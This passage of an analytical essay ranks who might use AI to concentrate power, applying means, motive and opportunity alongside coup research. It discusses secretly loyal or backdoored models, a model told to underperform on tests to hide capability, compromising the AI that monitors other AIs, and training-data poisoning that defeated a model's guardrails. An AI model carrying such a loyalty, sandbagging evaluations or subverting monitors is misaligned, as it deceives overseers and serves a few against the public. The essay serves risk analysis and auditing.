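# Ranking who might use AI to concentrate power: means, motive and opportunity

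## AI-enabled concentration of power and the three questions asked of each actor

AI-enabled concentration of power means that one person or a small group uses AI to gain control over major political decisions, without effective checks. Political scientists have long studied coups and dictatorships, and AI safety researchers have worried a lot about AI systems that escape human control. This problem falls between the two fields because the AI does what its few operators want. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people were working on the problem at the time of publication.

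Anyone who wants to prevent such an outcome has to decide whom to watch. The candidates on the list are people, offices and groups of five kinds. Leaders of AI companies direct the building of frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, and can use those systems before the public does. National executives, meaning presidents, prime ministers and the offices around them, already command soldiers and civil servants by law. Militaries hold the weapons and have strong competitive reasons to automate them. Ruling parties in autocracies face few courts or elections that could stop them from using AI against their own citizens. Small coalitions drawn from these groups, such as a minister, a general and a company founder, can pool assets that no member has alone.

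One way to rank the candidates is to ask three questions about each. What could the candidate use to take and hold power (means)? What reasons does the candidate have for taking it (motive)? What outside circumstances would make an attempt possible or easy (opportunity)?

### Why rulers have needed other people

No ruler has governed alone. Rulers need soldiers to fire when ordered, officials to process arrests, and workers to produce what the state taxes. Any of these people can refuse, and when enough of them do, the ruler's orders aren't carried out.

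In *Reflections on Violence*, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969) repeated a prediction that robot soldiers would replace human ones within a few years. The date was badly wrong, but the consequence she drew has held up better. She wrote that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, and that only robot soldiers could change this, because they might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) opens with this passage.

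Forethought's April 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* extends the argument to everyone else a ruler relies on. AI that does the work of civil servants removes officials who might stall or talk to journalists. If AI can also do the work of the wider labour force, a general strike would put little pressure on the ruler. A usurper could later use AI to replace even the supporters who helped him take power, which would make him more independent than any past dictator.

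The argument holds only if AI can replace the people whose refusal matters and will obey the usurper. A partly automated army may be enough because, as Forethought notes, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

Whether AI systems would obey is less certain, since they can also learn to refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. Claude is meant to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have required, and to refuse to help with them as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even when the request comes from Anthropic. An army of such systems would preserve the old check on power grabs. But whoever controls the training decides whether a system can refuse, and several of the candidates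 have a great deal of influence over training.

### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three risk factors that advanced AI would introduce.

An AI system has singular loyalty when it openly obeys one person or small group over laws and institutions. Suppose a country under threat of war rushes robot soldiers into service, and its engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first. If the head of state then gives an illegal order, some of the robots will carry it out.

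An AI system has a secret loyalty if it secretly serves someone other than those it appears to serve. A chief executive who has replaced his engineers with obedient AI could tell it to build such a loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would pass the loyalty to the next, until an army bought a system that had it. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal their aims until they can act on them. In April 2025, Forethought judged that this sort of deception was still basic and easy to detect, but expected it to become much harder to detect.

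Exclusive access means a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. For example, a handful of senior officials might be the only people cleared to use the best hacking systems, and one of them might use those systems to take over the army's automated weapons. Exclusive access is dangerous even if the army has automated nothing, because someone who has it could design and manufacture weapons in secret, without human workers who might reveal the project.

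These factors reinforce one another. An executive with exclusive access to the best research systems can plant secret loyalties that auditors with weaker tools will miss. The factors also affect the ranking because they favour different people. Singular loyalty favours those who already give orders, while secret loyalty favours those who build the systems. A head of state who is formally commander-in-chief, for example, has a respectable reason to ask that military AI obey him. Either group could gain exclusive access, which Forethought expects to narrow to a few executives or senior officials. Forethought names project leaders, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup.

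### Coup, self-coup and concentration without a seizure

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state or its armed forces. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt effort by soldiers or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, which lasted three, counts as a failure. The dataset excludes plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. It also excludes foreign invasions, such as the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin in 1979, but includes the 1953 coup in Iran, which Iranians carried out with the CIA's involvement.

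Those rules work well for a historical dataset, but they leave out two of the cases that matter most with AI. One is a company head who takes over a government with hacked drones, since he would be acting from outside the state. Forethought therefore uses "AI-enabled coup" more broadly, to cover outsiders who use AI. The other omitted case is a sitting president who wants more power, since he would not be unseating the current leader.

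That second case is a self-coup, or *autogolpe*, in which a leader already in office seizes further power by removing the checks on that office. In Peru in 1992, President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress and sent soldiers into the streets of Lima. Powell and Thyne excluded self-coups from their list. Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024) lists 147 between 1950 and 2022. It defines self-coups partly by their speed, whereas an "incumbent takeover" proceeds by incremental, quasi-legal steps. Goldsmith concedes that the two overlap and that scholars disagree about where self-coups have happened. A looser definition by David Pion-Berlin and his co-authors, quoted in TheCollector's *The Rise of the Autogolpe and Why These Inside Coups Succeed*, includes a leader who coercively interferes with another branch of government but leaves it formally open.

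Power can also concentrate without anyone seizing it. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which wins three of the nine seats on a council that runs all American AI development. Apex also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2035, AI from Apex and one other company drafts most of the proposals, evaluates the options and determines what the other members read. The executives could take over the council outright, but they don't need to. Power can also concentrate through tax revenue. If AI companies pay most of a country's taxes, its government loses a self-interested reason to keep its citizens healthy and content.

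Gradual concentration of power is hard to tell apart from ordinary success. Askell and colleagues suggest asking whether an actor gained power by methods that people widely recognise as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether it acted in the open. A company that grows rich by selling better products and can still lose in court does well on all three. Legality alone is not a sufficient test, because existing laws may not cover what capable AI makes possible, and a leader with enough influence can change them.

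Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, reserve "extreme" for cases in which an actor gains power through AI, uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and entrenches the result so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A self-coup that voters undo six years later is not extreme by this definition because it was not entrenched, but it is still a concentration of power while it lasts.

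### Means, motive and opportunity, before the crime

The three questions come from detective work. In *Dissecting a Criminal Investigation*, the criminologist Kim Rossmo (2021) calls motive, means and opportunity the classic crime requirements and matches them to the basic questions of any inquiry: motive to why, means to what and how, and opportunity to where and when. Detectives first gather suspects from records and tips, then narrow the list by description, behaviour or geography, and only then assess the motive, means and opportunity of those who remain. The answers don't prove guilt, since proof requires a witness, a confession or physical evidence.

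Means, motive and opportunity are questions asked in a murder inquiry, after the crime has happened. If there was one killer and the list of suspects is complete, the suspects' probabilities of guilt add up to one, and clearing one suspect raises the probability that each of the others did it. A ranking of people who might seize a government applies the same questions to an event that may never happen, so the probabilities need not add up to one. They may all be tiny. The top-ranked candidate may have a two per cent chance of trying, and ruling that person out doesn't make anyone else more dangerous.

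O. J. Simpson's murder trial shows how much the weight of a fact can change once a crime is known to have happened. Rory Sutherland recounts in the *Spectator* that the defence played down Simpson's earlier violence towards his wife on the ground that only one abused woman in 2,500 is killed by her abuser. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer replied that the court already knew she was dead. When an abused woman has been murdered, the chance that her abuser did it is about eight in nine. Of 100,000 abused women, one in 2,500 makes 40 killed by their abusers, and the eight-in-nine figure implies about five more killed by someone else. The chance that an abuser will kill is therefore 40 in 100,000, but the chance that he is responsible for a known murder is 40 in 45. A ranking of possible usurpers always estimates the first kind of probability, because the seizure of power has not yet happened.

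More generally, Rossmo measures the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the evidence if the suspect is guilty divided by the probability of finding it if the suspect is innocent. Multiplying the prior odds of guilt by this ratio gives the new odds. If a suspect matches a description of a white man in a black T-shirt, the ratio is barely above one, because so many innocent men match it too. The ratio is high if the description includes a purple Berlin Philharmonic T-shirt and a Sasquatch tattoo, because few innocent men would match it.

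Suppose, as an invented example, that contempt for the courts is five times as common among leaders who go on to seize power as among those who do not. If a detective has five equally likely suspects and finds a clue of that strength against one of them, the odds of that suspect's guilt rise from 1 to 4 to 5 to 4, or from 20 per cent to about 56 per cent. If a forecaster starts from a base rate of one leader in a thousand seizing power, the same strength of evidence raises the probability for a given leader from 0.1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, so that leader will still almost certainly not seize power.

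Davis and Follette (2002), in *Rethinking the Probative Value of Evidence*, made a similar objection to profiling evidence in American courts, arguing that a common trait is weak evidence of a rare act. Other scholars of evidence disputed their analysis, but the problem is relevant to heads of state and chief executives, since both jobs almost require ambition.

The three questions are also less reliable for forecasting than for solving a crime. A detective knows the weapon, the place and roughly the hour, and can rule out a suspect with an alibi, whereas a forecaster has to consider methods that may not exist yet and openings that the next war or election could create. The forecaster will also get no confession to correct a mistake. The ranking may also change what happens. If legislators read it and close an opening, the top-ranked actor may never try to concentrate power, and the forecast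 will look wrong even though it helped prevent the attempt. Asking about means, motive and opportunity is still a useful rule of thumb, because it keeps an analyst from focusing on the most unpleasant person without checking what that person could do.

### Attempt, success and harm

Calling one candidate more dangerous than another may mean that an attempt is more likely, that an attempt would be more likely to succeed, or that success would do more harm. Motive mainly affects the likelihood of an attempt, means mainly affect the likelihood of success, and opportunity affects both. Forethought suggests that many leaders may be opportunists who would consider seizing power only if a clear chance appeared. If so, greater means also make an attempt more likely. The three questions don't cover harm, which depends on which country the candidate would control, for how long, and what the candidate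 would do with it.

In an imaginary example, two people could use AI to concentrate power. One is the president of a mid-sized country who has openly quarrelled with its courts and whose soldiers are human and might refuse orders. The other heads the only frontier AI project in a very powerful country and supplies the systems that run much of that country's army, but has shown no political ambition.

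| | President | Project head |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt within ten years | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of success, given an attempt | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of a successful seizure | 6% | 1.2% |
| Harm if the seizure succeeds (president = 1) | 1 | 50 |
| Expected harm | 0.06 | 0.6 |

The president is the most likely to attempt a seizure of power and has the highest overall chance of a successful one. The project head is the most likely to succeed once an attempt is under way, and would do the most harm. The project head also leads by a factor of ten on expected harm, which is the chance of a successful seizure multiplied by the harm. The harm figure of 50 is a guess, but a large number is defensible. Forethought argues that a coup in the country at the frontier of AI development could give its leaders effective control over the rest of the world, and that they might stay in power indefinitely.

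The project head's lead on expected harm is also fragile. If the chance of an attempt is 0.2 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the two candidates are level, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell which figure is right by studying a person who has never tried to seize power. An analyst who publishes only the bottom row hides how much the result depends on that one estimate.

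## Listing the candidates, including those who are hard to see

The president and the project head in that example were easy to think of because people associate their jobs with power. Other candidates are easier to miss, and judging means, motive and opportunity carefully won't help if the person who later acts was never on the list.

The list can also help auditors decide which loyalties to test AI models for. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of a 2026 paper, suggests testing models for loyalty to a prioritised set of actors, with other actors as a comparison. Auditors who use this method are unlikely to test for loyalty to an actor missing from the list.

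### Person, office or institution

An analyst who lists people by name can study what they have said and done, which is the main way to judge motive. But people leave office, so a list of names can miss their successors. Suppose an analyst gives the current president a 5 per cent chance of attempting a self-coup, and gives the same chance to each of two successors expected during the period the ranking covers. The chance that at least one of the three will try is about 14 per cent, so the entry for the current president covers about a third of the risk.

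A list of names also leaves out people whose jobs don't exist yet. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the US government centralises frontier AI development in 2030 and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to lead the project, with very broad authority. Reeves replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and eventually surrounds the White House with combat robots. Someone listing candidates in 2026 would have no reason to name Reeves, but they could include "head of a national AI project", since a congressional commission has already called for such a project.

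Listing offices solves both problems, because legal authority and access to AI systems usually pass to the next holder. But motives belong to people, and an entry like "chief executive of a frontier AI company" covers both cautious and reckless ones, so the analyst has to score some average of them. Some people also have power that doesn't depend on their job. A founder who holds most of a company's voting shares can hand the chief executive's job to someone else and remain in control.

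Institutions are the worst choice of candidate to list for most purposes, because members of the same institution may be on opposite sides of an attempt to seize power. If a president used exclusive access to hacking tools to disband the legislature, as in another Forethought scenario, an entry for "the government" would include both the attacker and the victims. An entry for "the military" is just as unhelpful in a scenario where only a few officers are cleared to use the most advanced cyber tools. They hack the AI adviser that most of the armed forces consult and use it to tell everyone that a coup already has broad support. Companies can split too. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of Forethought's report, told 80,000 Hours that internal power struggles might leave one faction of an AI company in control of its AI workforce.

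A sensible list has offices as its entries, because means mostly come with the office. Motive depends mostly on the person, so each entry also notes the current holder and the date. The analyst should split an institution into separate entries wherever one part could act against another, and add a named person if that person would keep their power after leaving the job.

### Why obscure candidates score too low

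Presidents and chief executives give interviews, testify before legislatures and have biographers. Most engineers and intelligence officers leave almost no public record, so an analyst who looks for signs of ambition will find them mainly in famous people.

Suppose a thorough search would find signs of political ambition in 80 per cent of chief executives who want to seize power and in 10 per cent of those who don't. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 20 to 90, which cuts the odds that a particular chief executive is dangerous to less than a quarter of what they were. For an engineer who has never given an interview, the same search might find such signs in 2 per cent of the dangerous ones and 1 per cent of the rest. Finding nothing then has a ratio of 98 to 99, which barely changes the odds. The search therefore justifies a low score for motive for the chief executive but not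 for the engineer. It would be better to give the engineer the average score for people in similar jobs.

Secrecy also makes a candidate's means look smaller than they are. Forethought noted in April 2025 that AI companies did not have to disclose what their internal models could do. A small group with a secretly loyal model could also tell it to do badly on tests, so that outsiders would underestimate the group.

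Within a company, junior staff can be harder to watch than executives. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) singles out executives for scrutiny because they can override security controls and explain away unusual access. But it adds that junior researchers and engineers work directly with training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and that the rest of the organisation sees less of what they do.

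### How the size of a group changes the odds

An analyst who avoids these errors can still go wrong by considering obscure people one at a time and crossing each off because that person is very unlikely to try to seize power. There may be a thousand such people, so the chance that at least one of them will try may be too large to ignore.

If each of *n* people has a chance *p* of trying, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For five visible leaders with a 1 per cent chance each, that is 4.9 per cent. For a thousand insiders with a 0.02 per cent chance each, it is about 18 per cent, although each insider is fifty times less likely to try than each leader.

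A list of candidates could realistically reach a thousand. The LessWrong post *How Much Should We Worry About Secretly Loyal AIs* estimates that about 25 people or offices deserve high priority as possible beneficiaries of a secret loyalty: senior officials in adversary states, senior officials in the United States and its allies, and the leaders of AI companies. Including every technical insider with access to training systems at the leading companies would add perhaps 500 to 2,000 low-priority candidates. If each insider has a 0.02 per cent chance of making an attempt, the chance of at least one attempt is 10 per cent with 500 insiders and 33 per cent with 2,000.

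The figure of 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000, is invented. At one in 20,000, a thousand insiders would be no more likely to produce an attempt than the five leaders. There is no record of past attempts that anyone could use to tell the two rates apart. The calculation is a good reason to put insiders on the list, but it is weak evidence that their risk is 18 per cent.

The assumption that insiders act independently is also doubtful. Insiders at one company work under the same controls and live through the same crises, so their attempts would probably cluster. Without independence, the chance of at least one attempt among the thousand could range from 0.02 per cent, if they would all act in exactly the same circumstances, to 20 per cent, if no two would ever act in the same period. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a crisis destroys the company's controls, that each insider then has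 a 0.2 per cent chance of acting, and that nobody acts otherwise. Each insider's overall chance is still 0.02 per cent, but the chance of at least one attempt falls from 18 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the controls do fail, it rises to 86 per cent.

The bigger problem is that an engineer's attempt is much less likely to succeed than a president's. The table adds invented success rates for the same two groups.

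| | Five visible leaders | 1,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each one tries | 1% | 0.02% |
| Chance that at least one tries | 4.9% | 18% |
| Chance of success, given an attempt | 30% | 1% |
| Chance that at least one succeeds | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The insiders now rank far below the leaders. To rank equally, their attempts would have to succeed about a quarter as often as the leaders' do. Whether that is plausible depends on what an insider could do.

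### Engineers, security staff and deputies

Most of the research on this question concerns secret loyalties, because planting one can give someone without formal authority a great deal of power. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the paper behind the research agenda, lists an adversary state, an AI company executive or "another powerful actor" as possible beneficiaries. The beneficiary need not plant the loyalty personally. An engineer might plant a loyalty to a foreign government, or an executive might have an AI system plant one.

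Researchers disagree about who is most likely to try to concentrate power using AI. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk, but also mentions government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely to tamper with AI systems and insiders as moderately likely. The rankings differ partly because Banerjee and Aarne also count sabotage. A foreign agency that made American drones ignore certain targets would do serious damage without gaining control over anyone's political decisions.

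A lone engineer would find it hard to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent AI system. Forethought judged in April 2025 that doing so took so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. *How Much Should We Worry About Secretly Loyal AIs* also concludes that an individual researcher probably couldn't do it without a lot of help from AI. The natural approach would be to use the company's automated researchers once they are good enough. But the engineer would have to tell them what to do, probably in ordinary language, and the company could read the messages.

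Better AI would make each insider more capable, but automation would reduce their number. If a company replaced 980 of its 1,000 technical staff, and each of the remaining 20 independently had a 1 per cent chance of trying to use AI to concentrate power, the chance of at least one attempt would still be about 18 per cent. Executives would probably be among those who remain, because AI is likely to take over their jobs later than most.

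Experiments have shown that a planted loyalty can be hard to find. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to favour a particular actor under specific conditions. Auditors who had a realistic level of access and could only observe the models' behaviour couldn't tell them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for. These loyalties were narrow, however. The researchers also didn't have to hide their work from colleagues or get past a company's security, so the experiments are better evidence that auditors would miss a planted loyalty than that an engineer could plant one unnoticed.

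An outsider has also changed a deployed model. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get around the model's safety guardrails. One person did this without any access to the company, but creating a loophole in a chatbot falls far short of making an AI system that works for its attacker.

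The list should have separate entries for security staff and engineers, because security staff know where the monitoring is weak and some of them run it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker with access to the training process could compromise the AI system that monitors other AI systems. A security officer may be no more likely than an engineer to attempt to concentrate power, but could disable the monitoring that justifies a low risk estimate for every engineer.

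Deputies and advisers have a different advantage, which is that people treat their requests as coming from the boss. If a chief executive demands unmonitored access to the best models, somebody has to set it up, and a chief of staff or technical deputy may end up using it. A president's security adviser may decide which AI-written assessments the president reads. These people rarely appear on lists because their power looks like an extension of someone else's. An analyst can find them by asking who could use a leader's access for a month without the leader noticing.

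### Intelligence services and their recruits

Intelligence services belong on the list, including a country's own as well as foreign ones. They work in secret by law, their officers may have access to restricted hacking tools, and outsiders can't easily check how those tools are used. Each entry should name the office that controls the tools or access to them, since most of a service's employees will be unable to misuse either.

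Foreign intelligence services can also recruit people inside AI companies. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies personnel security methods to AI, describes human insiders ranging from those who act on their own initiative to those whom a hostile state manipulates, directs or coerces. This distinction affects the number of candidates, because ten engineers who work for one foreign service could all act on a single decision made abroad. The analyst should list the people who direct the service as one candidate and count the engineers among its means.

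*How Much Should We Worry About Secretly Loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have covert access to the leading companies by the time AI can do AI research on its own. States can also survive failure better than individuals. A company that catches a researcher planting a secret loyalty in an AI can fire and prosecute that person, and other companies will refuse to hire them, but a foreign intelligence service can send someone else. The main deterrent for a state is the diplomatic damage and possible retaliation that would follow discovery.

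Foreign plots belong on the list only if they meet the definition of AI-enabled concentration of power. A foreign leader who could use a secretly loyal AI system to steer another country's major decisions is a candidate. The leaders of an intelligence service that only wants to steal a model or disable a weapon are dangerous, but they belong on a different list.

### Coalitions of officials and executives

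An 80,000 Hours scenario about a fictional company, Apex AI, shows how an analyst could miss a coalition. Because Chinese competitors are only months behind Apex, the US government creates a classified national AI council under a programme called Project Fortress. Officials and company executives sit on the council together, and Apex has three of the nine seats. An analyst who scored Apex's executives separately would see a minority that the other members could outvote.

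By 2032 the council decides which AI systems the military buys and controls most of the tax base. The president then proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, Paradox AI, that would give the combined company 60 per cent of the computing power used to train and run American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the United States. Members of the public who ask their own AI advisers, most of which are Apex or Paradox products, are told that the merger is in the national interest, and the president's proposal fails.

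No single member could have arranged this, because the executives had the AI systems and the officials gave the council its legal authority and secrecy. Some officials may never have intended to help Apex, since most people in the scenario sincerely want to beat China. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but it shows why an analyst should score the group's combined means and how a coalition can form without a conspiracy.

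Listing every possible coalition is impractical, because twenty-five high-priority candidates can form 300 pairs and 2,300 groups of three. Most of these groups have no reason to work together, so the analyst can narrow them down by looking for people who already share a council, a large contract or a security clearance, and who each have something the others lack. Hadshar's examples suggest looking beyond AI companies and officials. She expects that the organisations that pull ahead could include chip suppliers and the governments of the countries where these companies are based.

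Large coalitions are also hard to keep secret. If each member independently has a 90 per cent chance of staying loyal, the chance that everyone does is 73 per cent in a group of three and 35 per cent in a group of ten. This favours small groups, especially if AI can do the work that would otherwise require more members. Secrecy matters much less for a coalition like the one in Project Fortress, whose members can openly defend each step.

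### Could an obscure actor hold power?

There is a good argument for leaving most of these people out. Seizing power requires others to obey, and people obey those who already have authority. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Forethought's Tom Davidson says this is why very senior officers lead most military coups. Even they may fail to keep power. Davidson describes a case in Ghana where the military took over, met widespread dissatisfaction, and handed power back to a more democratic government. An unknown engineer would presumably do worse. 80,000 Hours adds that people who are powerful today will fight hard to keep newcomers out.

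Davidson replies that sufficiently powerful AI might free a usurper from the dependence on other people that defeated Ghana's officers. He told AXRP that the secret loyalty of 10 per cent of military AI systems would be enough for a plotter if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. An obscure actor could also use a secretly loyal system to influence a president whom people already obey, without becoming prominent.

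All of these replies depend on AI being able to do far more of society's work than it can now, or on armed forces relying heavily on it. Until one of those conditions is met, the objection is a strong reason to give lone engineers a very low chance of success. It is a much weaker reason to leave out intelligence chiefs, presidential advisers or coalitions that include senior officials, because they already have authority or can use someone else's.

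### When to add a candidate and when to stop

Before adding a candidate, an analyst should be able to describe in general terms how that candidate would gain and keep control over political decisions. Many dangerous groups fail this test. Banerjee and Aarne consider terrorist organisations moderately likely to attempt attacks on AI systems, but expect them to manage only crude ones, such as tampering with public data. Such attacks could do harm without giving the terrorists political control. Banerjee and Aarne also include AI systems that pursue their own goals, but those belong to the separate problem of AI escaping human control.

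If a group has a plausible route, the analyst should multiply the number of people in it by the chance that each one tries and the chance that an attempt succeeds, using estimates at the high end of the reasonable range. The group belongs on the list if the result could change the order near the top or change which safeguards are worth funding. For example, 10,000 government contractors might each have a 0.001 per cent chance of making an attempt and a 0.1 per cent chance of success if they do. Together they add about 0.01 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for the five leaders in the table, so the analyst can leave them out. After several new groups in a row have produced results this small, the analyst should move on to assessing the candidates already listed.

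Security staff are an exception, because the multiplication counts only their own attempts and misses their effect on other people's attempts. The threshold should also be lower for a list that auditors will use to test models for secret loyalties, since testing for one more name takes little extra work and a missing name could leave a loyalty undiscovered.

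## Starting from the record: who has attempted coups and who succeeded

After listing the candidates, the analyst needs a starting estimate for each one before looking at their speeches or computing power. The obvious source is the record of past seizures of power. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, the largest public registry, covers 1945 to early 2026 and lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. Timoneda, using a different dataset, also finds that about half of all attempts since 1946 have failed. Attempts have therefore had roughly even odds of success once started. Those odds can't be assumed for a typical general, because plotters who expect to fail mostly don't try.

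### Disposition and opportunity

Political scientists usually explain coups with two factors, willingness and capacity. The distinction goes back to *The Man on Horseback* (1962), in which Samuel Finer asked why soldiers, who have the weapons, ever leave politics to civilians. He distinguished an army's disposition to intervene from its opportunity, which arises, for example, when a government depends on the army to stay in office.

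An army can have motive, opportunity, both or neither. We would expect an army with both to intervene and an army with neither not to. An army that has an opportunity but no wish to rule should also not intervene. We would expect an army that wants power but has no opportunity either to wait or to attempt a coup that fails for lack of support. The last two cases matter most to a ranking, because many candidates are strong on one factor and weak on the other.

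Later researchers often say "ability" where Finer said "opportunity", and they use either word for nearly everything except willingness. An army's tanks and a constitutional crisis can therefore fall into the same category. Under the three questions, tanks are means and a crisis is an opportunity, so an analyst who borrows a result from this research has to check which of the two the researchers measured.

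Motive alone is a poor predictor of coups. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, gives the example of Honduras, where a coup removed President Manuel Zelaya in 2009 after he tried to abolish presidential term limits. Ecuador had loosened its term limit a year earlier, and Nicaragua abolished its limits within six months of Zelaya's removal, but neither country's president lost office over it. Soldiers in all three countries had a similar grievance. Powell attributes the different outcomes to how easily plotters can organise in each country.

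### What changes attempts and what changes success

Powell tested this with yearly data on 151 countries from 1962 to 2008. His statistical model jointly estimates the chance that a country has a coup attempt in a given year and the chance that an attempt succeeds. It has to estimate them jointly because the attempts on record aren't a random sample of the attempts that people considered.

Powell measured willingness using military spending per soldier, on the theory that well-paid and well-equipped soldiers have less to gain from a coup. He measured ability using rival armed units, such as a presidential guard, which plotters would have to win over or defeat. He also looked at armoured vehicles per soldier. The table shows what happened as each measure rose from the 20th to the 80th percentile of countries.

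| Measure | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per soldier | Falls from 3.3% to 1.9% | Falls |
| Number and size of rival units | No clear change | Falls from 69% to 36% |
| Armoured vehicles per soldier | Falls by 31% | No clear change |

Rival units didn't stop people from attempting coups, but they made those attempts much more likely to fail. This is the best historical support for treating motive mainly as a cause of attempts and means mainly as a cause of success.

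Funding is harder to classify because it should make soldiers more content, but it also buys training and weapons that would help them if they rebelled. Powell's article *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* therefore predicts that a generous budget should reduce attempts but make any attempt more likely to succeed. The dissertation's results supported only the first prediction. Attempts in well-funded armies were less likely to succeed, and Powell suggests this was because the rest of the army had good reason to resist the plotters. An analyst should still consider both effects, because a policy that makes a candidate more content can also give that candidate more means to seize power.

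Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) for more than thirty years, used both methods. After taking power in 1965 he set out to build a professional army, and within a year its commanders had forced him to dismiss his prime minister. He then changed course, and by 1975 he had doubled spending per soldier. By 1980 Zaire had one of the world's most elaborate sets of rival forces, including a presidential division, a civil guard and several separate brigades, and as a result its army could barely fight.

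Powell found that purges, the removal of soldiers whose loyalty a leader doubts, had no reliable effect, perhaps because the purge itself creates enemies. When Kenya's president Daniel arap Moi filled the army with members of his own ethnic group, airmen from the groups losing power attempted a bloody coup in 1982.

A recent coup was the strongest predictor of another attempt. A country's chance of another attempt was 38 per cent the year after a coup, 17 per cent after five years without one, and about 5 per cent after ten.

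### Which causes survive three million models

Researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups. Most studies test a few of them in a handful of combinations, which lets an author choose the combination that suits a theory. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) tried to remove that choice in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* They gathered 66 proposed causes and a monthly record of 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, then ran more than three million regressions. Every model included the same core variables, such as income, economic growth, democracy and the time since the last coup. They tested each remaining cause alongside every combination of up to three others. A cause passed if more than 90 per cent of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on one side of zero.

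Their theory treats a coup attempt as a gamble. If *p* is the chance of success, *B* the plotter's gain from success and *C* the (negative) payoff from failure, a coup is worth attempting when *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C* is better than leaving things as they are. Motives affect *B* and *C*, and opportunities affect *p*. Most of the causes researchers have proposed mainly affect *p*, by making a coup easier or harder to organise.

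The causes that passed were mostly signs of a country in trouble: government crises, purges, general strikes, slow growth, past coups and harsh repression. Insecure property rights and having few democratic neighbours also passed. When Gassebner and colleagues compared each country only with itself over time, civil war passed too, but general strikes no longer did. Each government crisis raised the chance of an attempt in a given month by nearly 0.6 percentage points, a large increase given that only about 1 per cent of months contained an attempt.

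The result for repression was surprising, because the threat of torture or execution should deter plotters by making *C* worse. One possible explanation is that rulers repress most when they are already in danger.

Income and democracy failed the test, as did every measure of the military, including its size, its budget and the number of rival units. The military results only partly contradict Powell. Gassebner and colleagues studied only attempts, and Powell also found that rival units had no clear effect on attempts. The two studies do disagree about funding. Spending per soldier was statistically significant in only about 5 per cent of the models that compared countries within regions, so the claim that money keeps soldiers loyal deserves little weight.

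The result for democracy may come from sorting countries into only two groups, democracies and everything else. This puts regimes that mix elections with authoritarian rule in the same group as firm dictatorships, which could hide a difference between them. Powell used a scale instead and found that coup risk was highest in the mixed regimes, at about 5.8 per cent a year, compared with 1.1 per cent at either end of the scale.

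Gassebner and colleagues warn that failing such a strict test doesn't prove a factor irrelevant, and that passing it shows correlation and not cause.

### Military influence in government

*Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a more recent study by four master's students at the London School of Economics, used data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. Its model relied on the military's influence in government more than six times as much as on the next predictor. This doesn't mean that military influence makes a coup six times as likely.

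The result is plausible, though, because an army that already chooses ministers is close to controlling the government. When assessing other candidates, an analyst could therefore ask how many major decisions already depend on their consent, as well as what weapons or systems they control.

The students' other main predictors were declining electoral competition, stronger judicial limits on the executive, and a coup in the past five years, which added about ten percentage points to the predicted risk. To explain the surprising result on judicial limits, they suggest that in some countries the ruling group uses the courts against its opponents. Economic growth was a weak predictor in their models but passed Gassebner's test, so its role remains unsettled. A recent coup is the only predictor that Powell, Gassebner and colleagues, and the LSE students all support.

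The model rated Burkina Faso as high-risk before its 2022 coups because nine of the ten past cases most similar to it had ended in a coup. It missed the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in January 2023. The students say this is because a model built on military influence and regime type can't detect a crisis that grows out of political rhetoric and the decay of electoral norms. That is a serious gap for anyone ranking candidates in rich democracies, where much of the frontier AI is.

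### Coups as guesses about other soldiers

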